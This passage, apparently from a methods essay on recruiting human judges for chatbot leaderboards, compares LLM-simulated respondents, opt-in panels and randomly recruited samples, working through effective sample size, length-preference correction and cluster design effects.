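A value of 163 is impressive, since many studies have fewer people than that in their smallest groups. It also seems to contradict Ratto, who found simulated groups less accurate than the overall average. Differences in the questions may explain part of this. Weekly polls ask mostly about politics, where the views of Democrats and Republicans are well known, while Ratto also asked about things like access to services. Ratto's models also had to play a member of the group, whereas Bang and colleagues asked theirs what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

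YouGov recruits from its own online panel, so the figure of 163 measures how well the simulator predicts the answers of that panel's members. It does not count any error in how the panel represents a group. The simulators also did worst in surveys from Africa and Latin America, where organisers most need help. Even the best model there was only as informative as answers from 13 to 17 people.

Simulated voters would be a poor way to complete a chatbot ranking. Neighbouring models are often only a point or two apart, so even a 4-point error is too large. Organisers would also need real votes from each group to measure how useful the simulator is, which they lack. A language model that plays a voter may also favour answers that resemble its own.

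Simulation is more useful before a study begins. In the preregistered test that included the question about windows, ranking 22 candidate questions by their average simulated answer gave an order that correlated at 0.71 with the real one. The simulated answers also predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of four traits, but not for political ideology. An organiser could use such predictions to choose topics people are likely to disagree on, and then recruit people to judge the answers.

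### What random recruitment costs

Recruiting at random solves some of these problems. Pew recruits for its American Trends Panel by mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses from a list that covers 90% to 98% of the population (Pew Research Center, 2026). Nobody can join by clicking an advertisement, which keeps out people who sign up for panels to collect fees.

Most people invited to join the panel never do. In June 2026, 86% of the members Pew contacted for one survey took part, but Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 3% after accounting for people who declined to join or later left. Those who stay tend to be unusually engaged in politics and civic life. A task requiring long chatbot conversations would probably put off still more people, especially those who have never used a chatbot.

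Random recruitment is also expensive. AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* cites a survey provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. HUMAINE paid its participants about £2,250 per 1,000 comparisons, before any platform fees. Suppose, then, that a randomly recruited person costs ten times as much as a panel member, so that the same money buys 1,000 of one or 10,000 of the other. For a vote close to even, a sample of *n* people with a bias of *b* is worth

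$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{0.25}{b^2 + 0.25/n}$$

| Bias of the panel | What 10,000 panel members are worth |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 random people |
| 1 point | 2,000 |
| 1.5 points | 1,000 |
| 4 points | 154 |

The panel is better value only if its bias is below 1.5 points, assuming the random sample has no bias. That assumption is optimistic given the sample's 3% response rate.

### Correcting a large sample with a small one

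Organisers could buy both an opt-in sample and a random sample. SSRS, an American survey company, proposes using machine learning and a parallel random sample to find bad data in an opt-in sample. Organisers could also use the random sample to see how the opt-in participants' preferences differ from the public's.

Using a small random sample to correct the bias in a large panel gains almost nothing for a single pair of models. If 56% of 10,000 panel members and 52% of 1,000 randomly sampled people prefer model A, the estimated bias is 4 points, and subtracting it from 56% returns the random sample's 52%. The large panel helps only if the same bias affects many pairs, so that organisers can measure it on a few and correct the rest.

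A taste for long answers would be such a bias. Suppose panel members choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, while random people given the same answers do so 54% of the time. Arena's formula for style has a term for length, and the organisers could replace the panel's value for that term with the public's. If A beats B with 52% of the panel's votes and A's answers are always longer by the same amount, the correction would reduce A's share to about 46% and put B first. About 1,000 votes would measure the public's taste for length to within 3 points, and the organisers could then apply it to every pair on the leaderboard. They would have to repeat the measurement for other features of style, and could not correct for tastes they had not thought to measure.

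Organisers could reach people who are on no panel by working with libraries, churches, tenants' associations or language schools. Staff whom people already know could explain the study, lend a tablet and type for those who find it difficult. This might help older people take part. PRISM's quotas for them stayed empty, and many annotators over 55 in the Community Alignment project needed help by video call.

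People recruited through the same organisation tend to resemble one another. With 20 organisations, 25 people from each and a correlation of 0.05 between the votes of members of the same organisation, the design effect is 2.2, so the 500 people give about as much precision as 227 people sampled independently. Members also differ from people who belong to no organisation. Recruiting through organisations is therefore better for finding out whether a missing group has different preferences than for estimating a national average.

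### Which public to ask

The right remedy depends on whose opinion the organisers want. Dai distinguishes three definitions of the public: people who use AI, people recruited for a study or poll, and anyone who wants to report an experience. Records of real use show what people do with a chatbot when no researcher is involved, but usually not why they asked or whether the answer worked. Researchers can ask study participants about both, but the conversations are less natural.

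Organisers who know who will use a chatbot may recruit those people directly. A city that plans to replace its telephone helpline with a chatbot could draw a random sample from its list of callers, some of whom have no internet access and would never appear on Prolific.

Letting anyone report a problem can reveal harms that no organiser thought to ask about. For example, a woman whose chatbot misread her prescription can report an important error even if she represents nobody else. But people with a complaint have more reason to write than people without one, so the number of reports is weak evidence of how common a problem is or which model the public would prefer.
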